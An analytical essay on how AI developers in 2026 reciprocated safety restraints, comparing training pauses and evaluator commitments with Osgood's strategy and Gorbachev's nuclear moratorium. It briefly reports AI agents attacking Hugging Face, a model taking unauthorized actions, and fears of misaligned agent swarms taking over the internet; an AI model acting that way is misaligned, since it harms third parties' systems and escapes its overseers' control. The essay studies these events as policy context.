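AI developers have copied one another's safety policies since 2023, but a policy requires little sacrifice, and Osgood's method needs steps that require some. In August 2026 the companies began to take such steps by pausing training, and over the following months each had several chances to respond to the other. The record is short and messy, but it is the closest thing to a trial of graduated reciprocation between AI developers.

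### How safety frameworks spread

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. OpenAI followed with its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. A few days later, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish similar documents before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs that month.

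This is consistent with reciprocation, but also with at least two other explanations. METR, then called ARC Evals, had been promoting the idea among developers, so OpenAI might have written a framework without Anthropic's example. Most of the later companies were meeting a deadline they had accepted in front of governments. Anthropic probably influenced the content of the documents more than whether companies published them.

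In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), explains why companies copy one another in what he calls a "Race to the Top". When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few recruits have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice, and that customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect.

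This mechanism is nearly the opposite of Osgood's. A rival in GRIT holds back because the initiator has made it less afraid, whereas Amodei's version relies on the rival's fear of losing staff and customers and doesn't require either company to trust the other. It should work well for practices that recruits care about, but much less well for a delay to training, because a rival gains time by not matching the delay.

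Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the recruiting trick but suspects that some recruits name a practice only to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead the other company about how much the practice matters. He objects more to Anthropic pushing its rivals to race towards more powerful AI as well as better safeguards. Amodei admits the tension. He thinks the leading company has the most influence on the others' safety practices, but also that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

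### Anthropic's promises to match its rivals

Appendix A of Anthropic's current policy, which took effect in July 2026, contains three promises about competitors:

| Situation | Evidence Anthropic needs | What it promises | Will it delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | It has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, and clearly no competitor soon will | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
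| Competitors have strong safeguards | Every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it has caught up |
| One competitor has a better safeguard | The safeguard is significantly better, and Anthropic could copy it at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

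A model counts as highly capable if it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated research. It crosses the threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also does so if AI progress accelerates dramatically, meaning that Anthropic observes or expects twice the rate of progress it would see without much help from AI, plausibly because AI is automating the research. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, so the first two promises no longer concern a distant future.

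The two promises leave a large gap, however. The first ends when a competitor catches up, and the second doesn't apply if even one competitor at the frontier is careless. So if several developers are close together and one of them has weak safeguards, Anthropic has promised no delay. Amodei wrote in November that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and it would be hard to show that every one of them has contained catastrophic risk. Neither promise is likely to apply now.

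The third promise can apply at any time and to any model. Anthropic hopes that developers will invest in "legible demonstrations" of their safety so that such promises can prevent an accidental race to the bottom. It also says that it may do more than it has promised, and that it would strongly consider pausing in situations the appendix doesn't cover.

No other large developer appears to have published anything quite like this. OpenAI's competitor clause lets it lower its safeguards when a rival does, but doesn't commit it to following a rival that raises them. Google DeepMind warned that its adoption of the measures in its February 2025 framework might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. A generous reader could take this as an offer to follow, but Google DeepMind didn't specify what evidence of adoption it would accept or what it would then do.

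### Two pauses and a promise

OpenAI paused training for two weeks in August after its agents attacked Hugging Face. At the end of that month, Anthropic disclosed its own pause. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the company had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents came to light in late July. In one, its model Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions. Mills and Sabin (2026) report in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that Anthropic had earlier said it wouldn't need to pause if it followed its own safety guardrails.

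On 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for the industry to slow down. The same day, OpenAI reported that its AI agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day a human worked (Constantin, 2026, *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*).

Amodei published the first of his two essays six days later. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

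1. Every frontier developer gives embedded evaluators lasting access, similar to an employee's.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and unilaterally, and called on governments to require its rivals to do the same. Amodei added that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress.

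OpenAI's Sam Altman replied within hours in a post reproduced in Reece's *Pacing the frontier* (2026). He called the commitment to embedded evaluators "a great idea" and promised that OpenAI would make it too. He also agreed that the frontier needs pacing and promised more news soon.

*Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) describes this as OpenAI matching Anthropic's commitment. Two days later, Altman said that the shift towards safety would have a cost but would be worth it, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026). *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* (Kanchwala) reports that Altman also backed independent auditors and shared standards and, like Amodei, said that pacing did not mean stopping. The heads of SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind had also agreed with the call in Amodei's essay, but agreement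 alone is not a step of restraint.

On 22 September, ten days after the endorsements, rival developers were again putting out competing releases. Later that month, however, OpenAI held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it had fallen short on unauthorized behaviour. In October Altman explained to his staff three pacing proposals that the industry had discussed. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that OpenAI would soon discover how hard it is to pace the technology, let alone to get every frontier developer to agree on how to do it.

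### What Anthropic did in November

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text and other data. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to better secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company could extend it in January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the relevant paragraph of the announcement.

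The essay describes three separate restraints by Anthropic, which is why news reports differed on whether it had also stopped releasing models. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) described only a delay to training, while *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported a pause in general releases. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the passage on the two restraints besides the training delay. Anthropic had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models", pushing back some launches, until it could improve the filters that catch misuse. It had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

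The six weeks therefore apply to pretraining. The pause in releases had a different reason and no fixed length, although Johnson's summary conflates the two.

Anthropic will also try a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model in research meant to improve later models. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. A waiting period and a training delay were the last two steps on the ladder for developers A and B. Anthropic took both at once, with a shorter wait than A's and a longer training delay.

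Other changes may matter more. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely and was now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) adds that the company had repaired more than 18,000 security flaws in its own systems and built tightly restricted computing clusters to make its models harder to steal. According to Johnson, Anthropic's embedded evaluators now included SecureBio and Accenture as well as METR.

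### The steps against Osgood's rules

None of the companies said it was following Osgood, so the scores below measure resemblance. They cover the rules on advance announcement, invitation, acting without a rival's promise, and verification:

| Step in 2026 | Announced in advance | Invited a response | Went ahead without a rival's promise | Outsiders could check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training (August) | No | Not clearly | Yes | No |
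| Anthropic pauses some training (disclosed around 1 September) | No | Not clearly | Yes | No |
| Anthropic commits to embedded evaluators (12 September) | Yes, though METR had begun work in August | Yes, and asked governments to compel one | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI promises the same (12 September) | Yes | No, it was itself a response | It followed Anthropic's | Only once evaluators are inside |
| OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Partly | No | Yes | Partly: the model's absence, but not the reason |
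| Anthropic pauses general releases (disclosed 30 November) | No | Yes, through the essay | Yes | Partly, for the same reason |
| Anthropic delays pretraining (disclosed 30 November) | No, the delay had begun | Yes, through the essay | Yes | Only evaluators with its training plans |
| Anthropic tries a 14-day wait (announced 30 November) | Yes | Yes, through proposed legislation | Yes | Only evaluators with its usage records |

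The commitment on evaluators comes closest to Osgood's design and is the only step that a rival openly promised to match. The training pauses fit that design poorly because the companies treated them as repairs. A rival that learns of a pause after it has ended can't respond during it, and may well conclude that the company had to stop.

No step clearly followed Osgood's rule that the size of an initiative should depend on the last response. The sequence roughly fits the rule, since Anthropic took a step in September, OpenAI then promised to admit evaluators, and Anthropic took larger steps in November. But Amodei did not present the larger steps as a response to OpenAI. An antitrust lawyer would have advised him not to, particularly with a lawsuit over the September exchange under way.

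Almost all of this was new restraint rather than the return of a safeguard that a company had relaxed. The changelog in Anthropic's policy lists relaxed safeguards that the company could restore. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between its comprehensive assessments from three months to six. In May 2025 it decided that one of its security standards need not protect against sophisticated insiders. In February 2026 it dropped the promise not to train dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

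The steps of 2026 did not clearly reverse either of the first two changes, though the restricted clusters may make theft by insiders harder. The pretraining delay comes closest to reversing the third. Anthropic delayed a training run because its security and alignment were not yet good enough, much as its old policy could have required. But it did so once, by choice, and has not restored the promise. New restraint is also easier to announce than the return of an old safeguard, because the company doesn't have to admit that it let one lapse.

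### Did one step cause another?

OpenAI and Anthropic each paused training just after discovering that their own models had broken into other people's systems. Each company was probably reacting to its own discovery rather than to the other's pause. Anthropic's pause had lasted several weeks by the end of August, so it must have begun around the same time as OpenAI's or earlier.

On 12 September, by contrast, Altman referred to Amodei's proposal of the same day and promised to do the same thing, which could hardly be a coincidence. Amodei's essay surely determined the timing and wording of OpenAI's promise. It is harder to say whether OpenAI would have admitted evaluators later anyway. Altman wrote that pacing had been a main topic of discussion at the company for weeks, and Pachocki had called for a slowdown before Amodei's essay appeared. On that evidence, OpenAI has some claim to have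 moved first, at least in words.

The two reasons Amodei gave in September also point to a shared cause rather than a response to a rival's restraint. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, as it did more of the work of building its successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, a rival's accident that had shown him what a swarm of misaligned agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet, and he wanted every developer to act as if the incident had happened to it.

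Employees had applied pressure even earlier. In the July open letter, 1,224 employees of frontier developers asked the American government to support tools for pacing automated AI development. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, took it as proof that many of them expected their own research to accelerate soon and were frightened by this. An executive who ignored the letter risked losing staff to a rival who didn't, so both companies had a reason to act even if neither cared what the other did.

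By November Anthropic had further reasons. More than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. American voters had just shown their hostility to AI in the midterm elections, and the Democrats' leader in the House had promised to make regulation a priority. Amodei also mentions a White House Accord on Super Intelligence that favoured industry-wide steps such as embedded evaluators. If OpenAI or Google now admits evaluators, it may be doing so to satisfy the White House rather than to match Anthropic.

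If incidents drive restraint, each company should act after its own accidents and take steps that fit what went wrong, as happened with the pauses of August and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra. If companies answer one another, a step should follow a rival's announcement and resemble it, as OpenAI's promise on evaluators did. Anthropic's delay in November fits neither explanation very well, because Amodei denied that any incident prompted it and no rival had announced a comparable delay. Public pressure, the approach of legislation and Anthropic's own concern about its security are all plausible causes, but outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

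The one good example of a company matching another's safety step is a promise about access. Kennedy's exchange with Khrushchev also had several possible causes, but by the autumn of 1963 the Soviet Union had signed a treaty and stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. The promise made in September has yet to result in evaluators working at OpenAI with access to its systems.

### How much Anthropic gave up

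Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where rivals are only months apart. At the doubling times used earlier for a one-month delay, a rival that kept working while Anthropic stopped completely would gain about 15% in software and 21% in cybersecurity. Anthropic, however, has delayed only one stage of one model.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly understates the effect. Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods during the delay, and the run that starts in January will benefit from whatever they find.

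He is more enthusiastic about the waiting period, which is the less conspicuous of the two steps but probably does more to slow automation. If Anthropic kept its 14-day wait the whole time AI was taking over AI research, he expects that this would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, the delays would be about two months for AI research and three and a half to five months for white-collar work. These are medians of very wide distributions, and they assume that Anthropic makes an experimental wait its regular practice.

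Amodei and Lifland are partly measuring different things. Delaying dangerous capabilities by a few days does little for the public. But a rival trying to judge Anthropic's intentions needs to know what Anthropic has sacrificed, and a company that releases its next flagship six weeks late may lose customers even if its research barely slows. The delay is therefore a real signal to rivals, though a weaker one than six weeks suggests.

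Commenters under StanislavKrym's post argued over whether the delay was a signal at all. Archimedes asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining a generation of models and be using its chips for the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. The delay would then closely resemble the Soviet announcement of March 1958, which came just after a series of tests had ended. Heather A. Cam noted that the six weeks would end at about the time the new Congress convened.

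Other commenters defended Anthropic. RogerDearnaley pointed to the researchers it had moved to safety work, and argued that it is rational for the company to ask everyone to slow down but not to stop alone, given its belief that others would build AI less safely. Afterimage thought a fake pause would throw away Anthropic's reputation for very little gain, except in the last few months before superintelligence, when the gain might be enormous. A rival would worry that Anthropic might fake a pause during those months.

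The transfer of staff may be the best evidence of Anthropic's intentions. A company that only wanted to look careful could call a gap between training runs a delay. But moving more than 100 people, some of them senior, off the teams that build its models would slow down a company trying to get ahead of its rivals, and embedded evaluators could see whether those people had really changed jobs.

Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, and according to Ortutay they closed 15.9% higher. This is weak evidence that investors welcomed the delay, because it covers only one day and rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough against encryption were also circulating that weekend. But if markets do reward a delay, rivals can infer less from it about the company's intentions, because a company intent on racing would get the same reward. Rivals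 would also find the delay easier to match, since their boards would have less to fear from shareholders.

The critics also complain more broadly that Anthropic is aiming too low. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, which would require an agreement with China, and he would prefer a pause in AI research as soon as possible. Mowshowitz doubts that careful operation and moderate caution can be enough, and calls the "top" that Anthropic is racing towards "woefully inadequate". Even if both are right about the danger, the steps could still have been useful as an opening. Osgood meant the first steps to be too small to solve the problem, and their value depended on what came next.

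### The answers by early December

OpenAI published its own proposal for shared safety standards on 30 November, the same day as Amodei's essay. The two companies seem to want similar rules, but the proposal is unlikely to be a considered response so soon, and it does not commit OpenAI to a delay. None of OpenAI, Google, Meta or SpaceXAI appears to have announced a pretraining delay or waiting period in response to Anthropic's by 6 December.

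A week is too short to count as a refusal. OpenAI may also think it has already done its part, since it paused training in August and gave up a release in September. RogerDearnaley estimated that OpenAI's safety problems that autumn had slowed it about as much as Anthropic's delay. If OpenAI sees it that way, each company could believe the other should take the next step.

Anthropic has set itself a January deadline to decide whether its security and alignment have improved enough to begin the run. By then it will also know whether any other developer has followed its example.

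## When a rival does not answer

Anthropic has put off training its next model until at least January, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Other developers may not have done anything similar by then. Osgood advised initiators to keep going for a considerable period without an answer, but he didn't say how long, or what to do about an answer that is late, half-hearted or hostile. Mikhail Gorbachev faced this problem in the 1980s, when he stopped Soviet nuclear tests for nineteen months while the United States carried on testing.

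### Gorbachev's moratorium

On 10 June 1985, three months after taking office, Gorbachev wrote to President Reagan proposing that both countries stop nuclear testing. On 28 July he told Reagan that the Soviet Union would stop on 6 August whatever the United States did. The moratorium would last until 1 January 1986, and longer if the Americans also stopped. The Americans kept testing, but Gorbachev kept extending the moratorium: in January 1986, as part of a plan to abolish nuclear weapons by 2000; in May, in his speech on the Chernobyl accident; in August; and in January 1987.

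In their study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Bidgood and Revill count more than 20 American tests in that time. The final version of the Soviet pledge held only until the first American test of 1987, which took place on 3 February. The Soviet Union tested later that month.

Gorbachev did much of what Osgood recommended. He announced the step in advance, carried it out without a promise from Washington, and persisted. But with each extension he repeated the same step and asked for the same response, whereas Osgood wanted the initiator to vary its steps and let the rival choose how to respond.

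The American government kept testing partly because Moscow had abruptly ended an earlier moratorium in 1961. Jack Matlock, later the American ambassador in Moscow, recalled that many officials were determined "never to be taken in again" by a moratorium without verification.

Officials also disliked the way Gorbachev announced it. His letter reached Reagan only a day before Soviet television carried the news, which Matlock called typical Soviet procedure when Moscow expected no agreement. The White House hurried to invite Soviet experts to measure a test in Nevada, and published the invitation just before Gorbachev's announcement. The Soviet news agency dismissed the invitation as a distraction. Within two days, each government had concluded that the other's offer was a publicity exercise.

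The timing was also bad, because the United States was in the middle of a nuclear modernisation programme that Reagan had launched in 1981, while the Soviet programme had slowed. Some American officials believed the Soviet Union had carried out unusually many tests just before it stopped. Reagan told reporters that the Soviets had "finished their tests" and that a mutual halt would keep the United States from catching up. Some of his advisers also suspected that Gorbachev wanted to obstruct the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defence programme. Their suspicion had some basis, since a Soviet paper written before the 1986 Reykjavik summit discussed how limits on testing could hold back American directed-energy weapons.

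In December 1985 Reagan settled on a broader reason to keep testing: the United States would have to test nuclear weapons as long as it relied on them for its security. Inspections could not remove that reason. American seismologists weakened the argument about verification when they set up instruments in Kazakhstan the following summer, but the tests in Nevada went on. Gorbachev could show patience by extending the moratorium, but a halt would still have kept Washington from testing new weapons, which it wanted to do. He might have done better to try a step that Washington could match without giving up its programme.

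### Failure or preparation?

While it lasted, the moratorium failed to produce a joint halt or any new limit on testing. But American and Soviet experts met six times in Geneva between July 1986 and July 1987 to discuss testing. In September 1987 the two governments agreed to begin full negotiations before the end of the year. In 1988 they measured explosions at each other's test sites, and in 1990 they ratified two treaties from the 1970s that limited the size of underground explosions. Bidgood and Revill think the moratorium contributed to these agreements by helping to revive the subject.

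Several scholars also see a delayed benefit. Alan Collins argues that Soviet persistence began to break down Western distrust. Goldstein and Freeman find that it improved the Soviet Union's image among the American public, allied governments and a few members of the Reagan administration.

The case for a delayed answer has weaknesses, however. Reagan had already proposed in September 1984, ten months before the moratorium, that the two countries visit each other's test sites, so the measurements of 1988 look more like a late Soviet acceptance of his idea than a late American acceptance of Gorbachev's. The treaties allowed both countries to keep testing weapons of up to 150 kilotons. Gorbachev was also making large concessions on missiles in the same years, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the moratorium. Congress did halt American tests in 1992, a year after Gorbachev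 began another moratorium, but by then the Soviet Union no longer existed.

The moratorium probably improved Gorbachev's reputation but did little to change American testing. As a superpower, the Soviet Union could tolerate that result, because it lost nineteen months of tests but kept its deterrent. An AI developer would find it harder to wait three years for its reward.

### What makes an answer more likely

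Bidgood and Revill compared the moratorium with the nuclear cuts of 1991 and President Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons in 1969. They conclude that unilateral steps can bring reciprocation or prepare for an agreement even when rivals distrust each other deeply, but that the result may come late and indirectly. Success depended on whether the rival thought the initiator was sincere, how advanced each side's weapons programmes were, domestic politics, the economy, and overall relations between the two sides. As they acknowledge, three cases can't establish much. All three also involved the same two superpowers.

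Their practical advice is more specific, and some of it would be awkward for AI developers:

| Advice to the initiator | The moratorium of 1985 | An AI developer's version |
|---|---|---|
| Talk to the rival privately before going public | Reagan had a day's notice | Risky under competition law; a regulator could hear first |
| Act when both sides are at a similar stage of modernisation | The United States was in mid-programme | Announce soon after the rival's major release |
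| Choose a costly step that is hard to reverse | Moscow could resume at any time | Promise a fixed term |
| Show publicly that the step has happened, even if nobody answers | American seismologists came in 1986 | Let embedded evaluators publish a yes or no |
| Connect it to wider negotiations | Gorbachev wanted to unblock the arms talks | Propose the same safeguard as a common standard |

The advice to choose steps that are hard to reverse conflicts with Bunn's view that reversibility protects the initiator. Both are right, because a rival learns more from a step that the initiator can't easily take back, but the initiator also loses more if the rival ignores it. A fixed term is a reasonable compromise, because the initiator gives up the right to stop early but can stop when the term ends.

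The biological weapons case shows that a rival can pretend to reciprocate. After Nixon renounced biological weapons, the Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning them, then secretly built an enormous programme to make them. The United States could survive the deception because it still had its nuclear deterrent and had never relied on Soviet compliance for its security.

An initiative that fails may still slow a race for a while. In the annex to the UNIDIR study, Dmitry Stefanovich argues this about Russia's moratorium on deploying intermediate-range missiles, which Moscow declared in 2019 and has since abandoned. His claim is hard to test, and NATO rejected the offer because it believed Russia had already deployed such a missile. Rabia Akhtar, writing in the same annex about India and Pakistan, argues more modestly that unilateral steps can gain time and make a rival more predictable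 in a tense period, even if they never lead to a negotiation.

### A rule for the initiator

Neither Osgood nor the UNIDIR study turns this into a procedure. The one below is an attempt to do so for developer A and its closest rival, B. A should settle four things before it announces anything:

- **A term.** Each step lasts six months, and A doesn't cut it short because of a rumour about B.
- **A floor.** A lists the safeguards that it will keep whatever B does, such as a biological misuse filter.
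- **A loss limit.** A decides how much of its lead it is willing to lose in total. It announces no step that could take it past the limit if B did nothing for the whole term.
- **A time limit.** If B hasn't answered after eighteen months, A stops waiting.

The next move then depends on what B has done:

| B's behaviour | A's next move |
|---|---|
| Silence while the term is still running | Wait |
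| Silence at the end of the term | Renew the step and add a different one that is about as small |
| Silence at the end of a second term | Hold: renew both steps and add nothing |
| A partial answer | Hold, and look again after another term |
| A full answer | Renew the step and take a larger one |
| Exploitation | Withdraw the latest step only, when its term ends |
| No answer after eighteen months, or no room left under the loss limit | Let steps above the floor lapse, latest first |

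Six months is long enough for a slow organisation to respond. In the earlier example, a rival with strong bureaucratic habits made 88% of its eventual response to a permanent step within six months and 99% within a year. A response that is partial at six months may still become complete, so A holds instead of retreating.

Silence also makes it less likely, in A's estimate, that B is a conditional cooperator. Suppose A starts with a 0.3 chance that B is one, and that 43% of conditional cooperators and 80% of racers ignore any given step. The 43% is the share of students who defected needlessly in Yoder and Haynes's experiment. One silence lowers the chance to 0.19, a second to 0.11 and a third to 0.06. The real fall would be smaller, because a company that was too slow or suspicious to answer the first step will often ignore the second for the same reason. This is another reason for A to make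 the second step different from the first.

A has to distinguish silence from exploitation, which isn't always easy. B is silent if it carries on as it would have anyway, as the United States did in 1985 and 1986 when it tested nuclear weapons at roughly its usual pace. B exploits A's restraint if it uses the opening to do something new, such as bringing a release forward or dropping one of its own safeguards because A's customers are already complaining about A's.

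A should keep most of this private, along with its list of acceptable answers. It can announce how long each step will last, but a racer that knew the time limit would wait it out.

### Three rounds between two developers

Suppose that A leads B by 42 days and sets its loss limit at 21 days. In each six-month round, the filter shortens A's lead by 2 days, admitting outside evaluators shortens it by 3, and releasing a model to vetted customers a month before everyone else shortens it by 10. These three figures are invented.

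| Round | A's steps | B's response | A's cost | B's cost | A's total net loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Filter | Nothing | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | Filter, evaluators | Matches both | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | Filter, evaluators, staged release | Keeps evaluators, drops its filter, launches to everyone during A's month of limited access | 15 | 3 | 14 |

After the first round, A renews the filter and adds evaluators, a different kind of step that B's safety staff may find easier to support. B matches both, so A takes a larger step, which B exploits in the third round.

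A then tells its customers that everyone will get its next model at the same time, but it keeps the filter and the evaluators. If B continues as before, A now loses 2 days a round, so it can go on for another three rounds before nearing its limit. If it had also kept the staged release, one more round like the third would have taken its loss to 26 days. If B restores its filter, A can treat that as an answer and try a larger step again.

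A developer with a competitor clause like OpenAI's could have responded to the third round by weakening its filter until it was only slightly better than B's. That would have saved it at most 2 days of lead and left the public with two poorly guarded models. A instead withdraws only the staged release, which recovers most of the advantage B was exploiting without starting a new cascade of weakened safeguards.

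If B had admitted evaluators in the second round but kept a veto over what they published, A would have counted this as a partial answer, renewed its two steps and not taken a third. If B had never answered, A would have lost 2, 5 and 5 days in the three rounds, a total of 12 of its 42 days. It would have learned that B was probably not going to cooperate, and it would have ended with at least the filter in place.

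The arithmetic is more exact than any real company could manage, because nobody can measure to the day how much lead a developer loses by admitting evaluators. But A can still set a limit on that loss in advance, before its executives grow attached to the policy or tired of defending it.

### The dispute over stopping alone

In the autumn of 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander published *Against SURA*, an essay on whether a careful developer should stop when its rivals won't. SURA is his abbreviation for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the definition in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. SURA holds that companies that take the dangers seriously must stop whether or not they expect the race to continue, that their employees should quit, and that countries should restrict AI even if others don't. Alexander adds that the strategy has "no plan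 for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway".

Alexander would prefer a mutual pause, which he calls Plan A, but thinks it probably won't happen, so he wants to protect a fallback, Plan C. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, summarises Plan C in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). The safety-minded companies would widen their lead, agree on a pause among themselves when AI is about to become extremely dangerous, and use the lead to make one system safe. They would release that system just before less careful developers caught up. If the safety-minded companies stopped now, they would have no lead left to use this way.

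Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thinks this argument overlooks the better kind of pause. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), he proposes that a leading company stop its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capabilities experiments too. The company would move the staff to safety research and products instead of dismissing them, and would resume training if this did not lead others to pause. It would define the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, which is far easier than agreeing on a definition with everyone else. If others joined, it would adapt the definition to suit them.

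Irving argues that a conditional promise, to pause if others do, is not always easier to get from a company than a pause, even though a company willing to stop alone would seem willing to stop with others. In Irving's view, the promise requires the company to act later on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and how they will react, which companies seldom do. Anthropic's recent conduct supports this view. Its written promises to delay depend on conditions that rivals are unlikely to meet or that it could hardly confirm, but it delayed a training run in November without waiting for any of them. A conditional promise works better when everyone can see whether the condition holds, as with Kennedy's pledge on atmospheric tests.

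Alexander's objection is weak against the rule for A and B. In a later reply to Buterin, which Pace (2026) quotes in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, he compares stopping alone to a country giving up all its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs. Osgood also rejected that policy. A has a limit on its losses and a plan in case B doesn't answer, so it isn't stopping alone in Alexander's sense.

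Part of Alexander's argument still holds, though. The days that A gives up in the first year may be days it badly wants at the critical moment. How much this matters depends on whether a lead lasts. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, argues that Anthropic will probably end up with less than a month of lead to use. If so, Plan C would provide much less time for safety work than promised, but A's 14 days would also be a large share of that lead. A company that saves its lead also has to recognise the critical moment, and its rivals have to believe that it will stop then, even though they can't tell it from a racing company before that.

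Irving's pause fits the rule better, since it ends if nobody follows, but it is a very large first step. If A stops all its work on capabilities, it loses about a day of lead each day, so with a 21-day limit it can stop for three weeks. The slow rival in the earlier example makes only 30% of its eventual response in a month, so A would often have to resume before B had decided anything.

A could avoid this problem by announcing in January that it will pause for three weeks in April. B would then have three months to decide, and A would lose nothing in the meantime. Each day of the pause might also set A back by less than a day if the transferred staff improved A's products. B would learn more about A's intentions from a pause than from a filter, because a developer intent on racing would be reluctant to pause. However, B could use the notice to plan a launch for April.

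The pause in AI research that Lifland prefers would be a larger step still, meant to buy time and show China that the United States is serious. The United States would then try hard to negotiate. If China were determined to race anyway, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing. This plan is structured much like the rule, but the United States would continue to hold back after a refusal and use other means to slow China down.

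The dispute stems from a disagreement about where the danger comes from. Alexander compares a safety-minded company to a country defending itself, or to the less bad party in an election. Pace compares it to a company that starts building a doomsday device because its staff are more upstanding than its competitor's. If the main danger is that a careless rival gets there first, A should care a great deal about B's silence and end its pause on time. If A's own next model is dangerous enough, A should not resume merely because B never stopped. The time limit suits restraint meant to win a response from B, and A should include in its floor anything it needs for its own safety.

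### Rivals that stay out

A and B also have other competitors. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, sides with Alexander partly because a pause by the leaders would let trailing companies catch up and push everyone towards riskier strategies. Mechanize, a company in the AI industry, sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent. His objection is sound for a long pause, but its strength against a short one depends on how far behind the other companies are.

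Other American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months behind. In the passage that StanislavKrym reproduces, Amodei adds that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. In one comparison of particular models, the gap was six months, at the lower end of that range. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October 2026, scored 162 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. According to a reply under Abu Baker (2026), *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, an American model first passed that score on 23 April that year.

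The gap could also be shorter, since Epoch AI's 2025 estimate for open-weight models was about three months. Both figures compare released models, so they exclude any models either side has not released.

Suppose that A and B both slow down and want to stay at least two months ahead of a developer C that never does. The table shows how long they could keep it up:

| C's distance at the start | A and B stop completely | They work at half speed | They work at nine tenths of full speed |
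|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1 month | 2 months | 10 months |
| 6 months | 4 months | 8 months | 40 months |
| 12 months | 10 months | 20 months | 100 months |

Abu Baker argues that American companies could slow down for about a month without risking their lead over China, and that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would have to coordinate. The table supports this if the lead is six months. If it is three months, stopping completely for a month would use up all the time they have.

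Small steps set a developer back much less. In the third round of the example, A lost 15 days in six months, or about 8% of its progress. If both leaders slowed down by that much, a developer six months behind would need about four years to get within two months of them, and one three months behind would need a year. A laggard therefore hardly limits the leaders' use of filters, evaluators or even staged releases, but it does limit their use of pauses.

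The table probably overstates C's speed, because trailing developers often learn from the leaders' published methods and train on their models' answers. If C lost half a month of progress for every month the leaders stopped, all the times in the table would double. But a developer that stole the leaders' latest weights could close most of the gap overnight, so A and B can safely show more restraint if they protect their models well.

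Nothing in the table supports the many years of slowdown that Lifland thinks necessary. For restraint that deep, C has to join.

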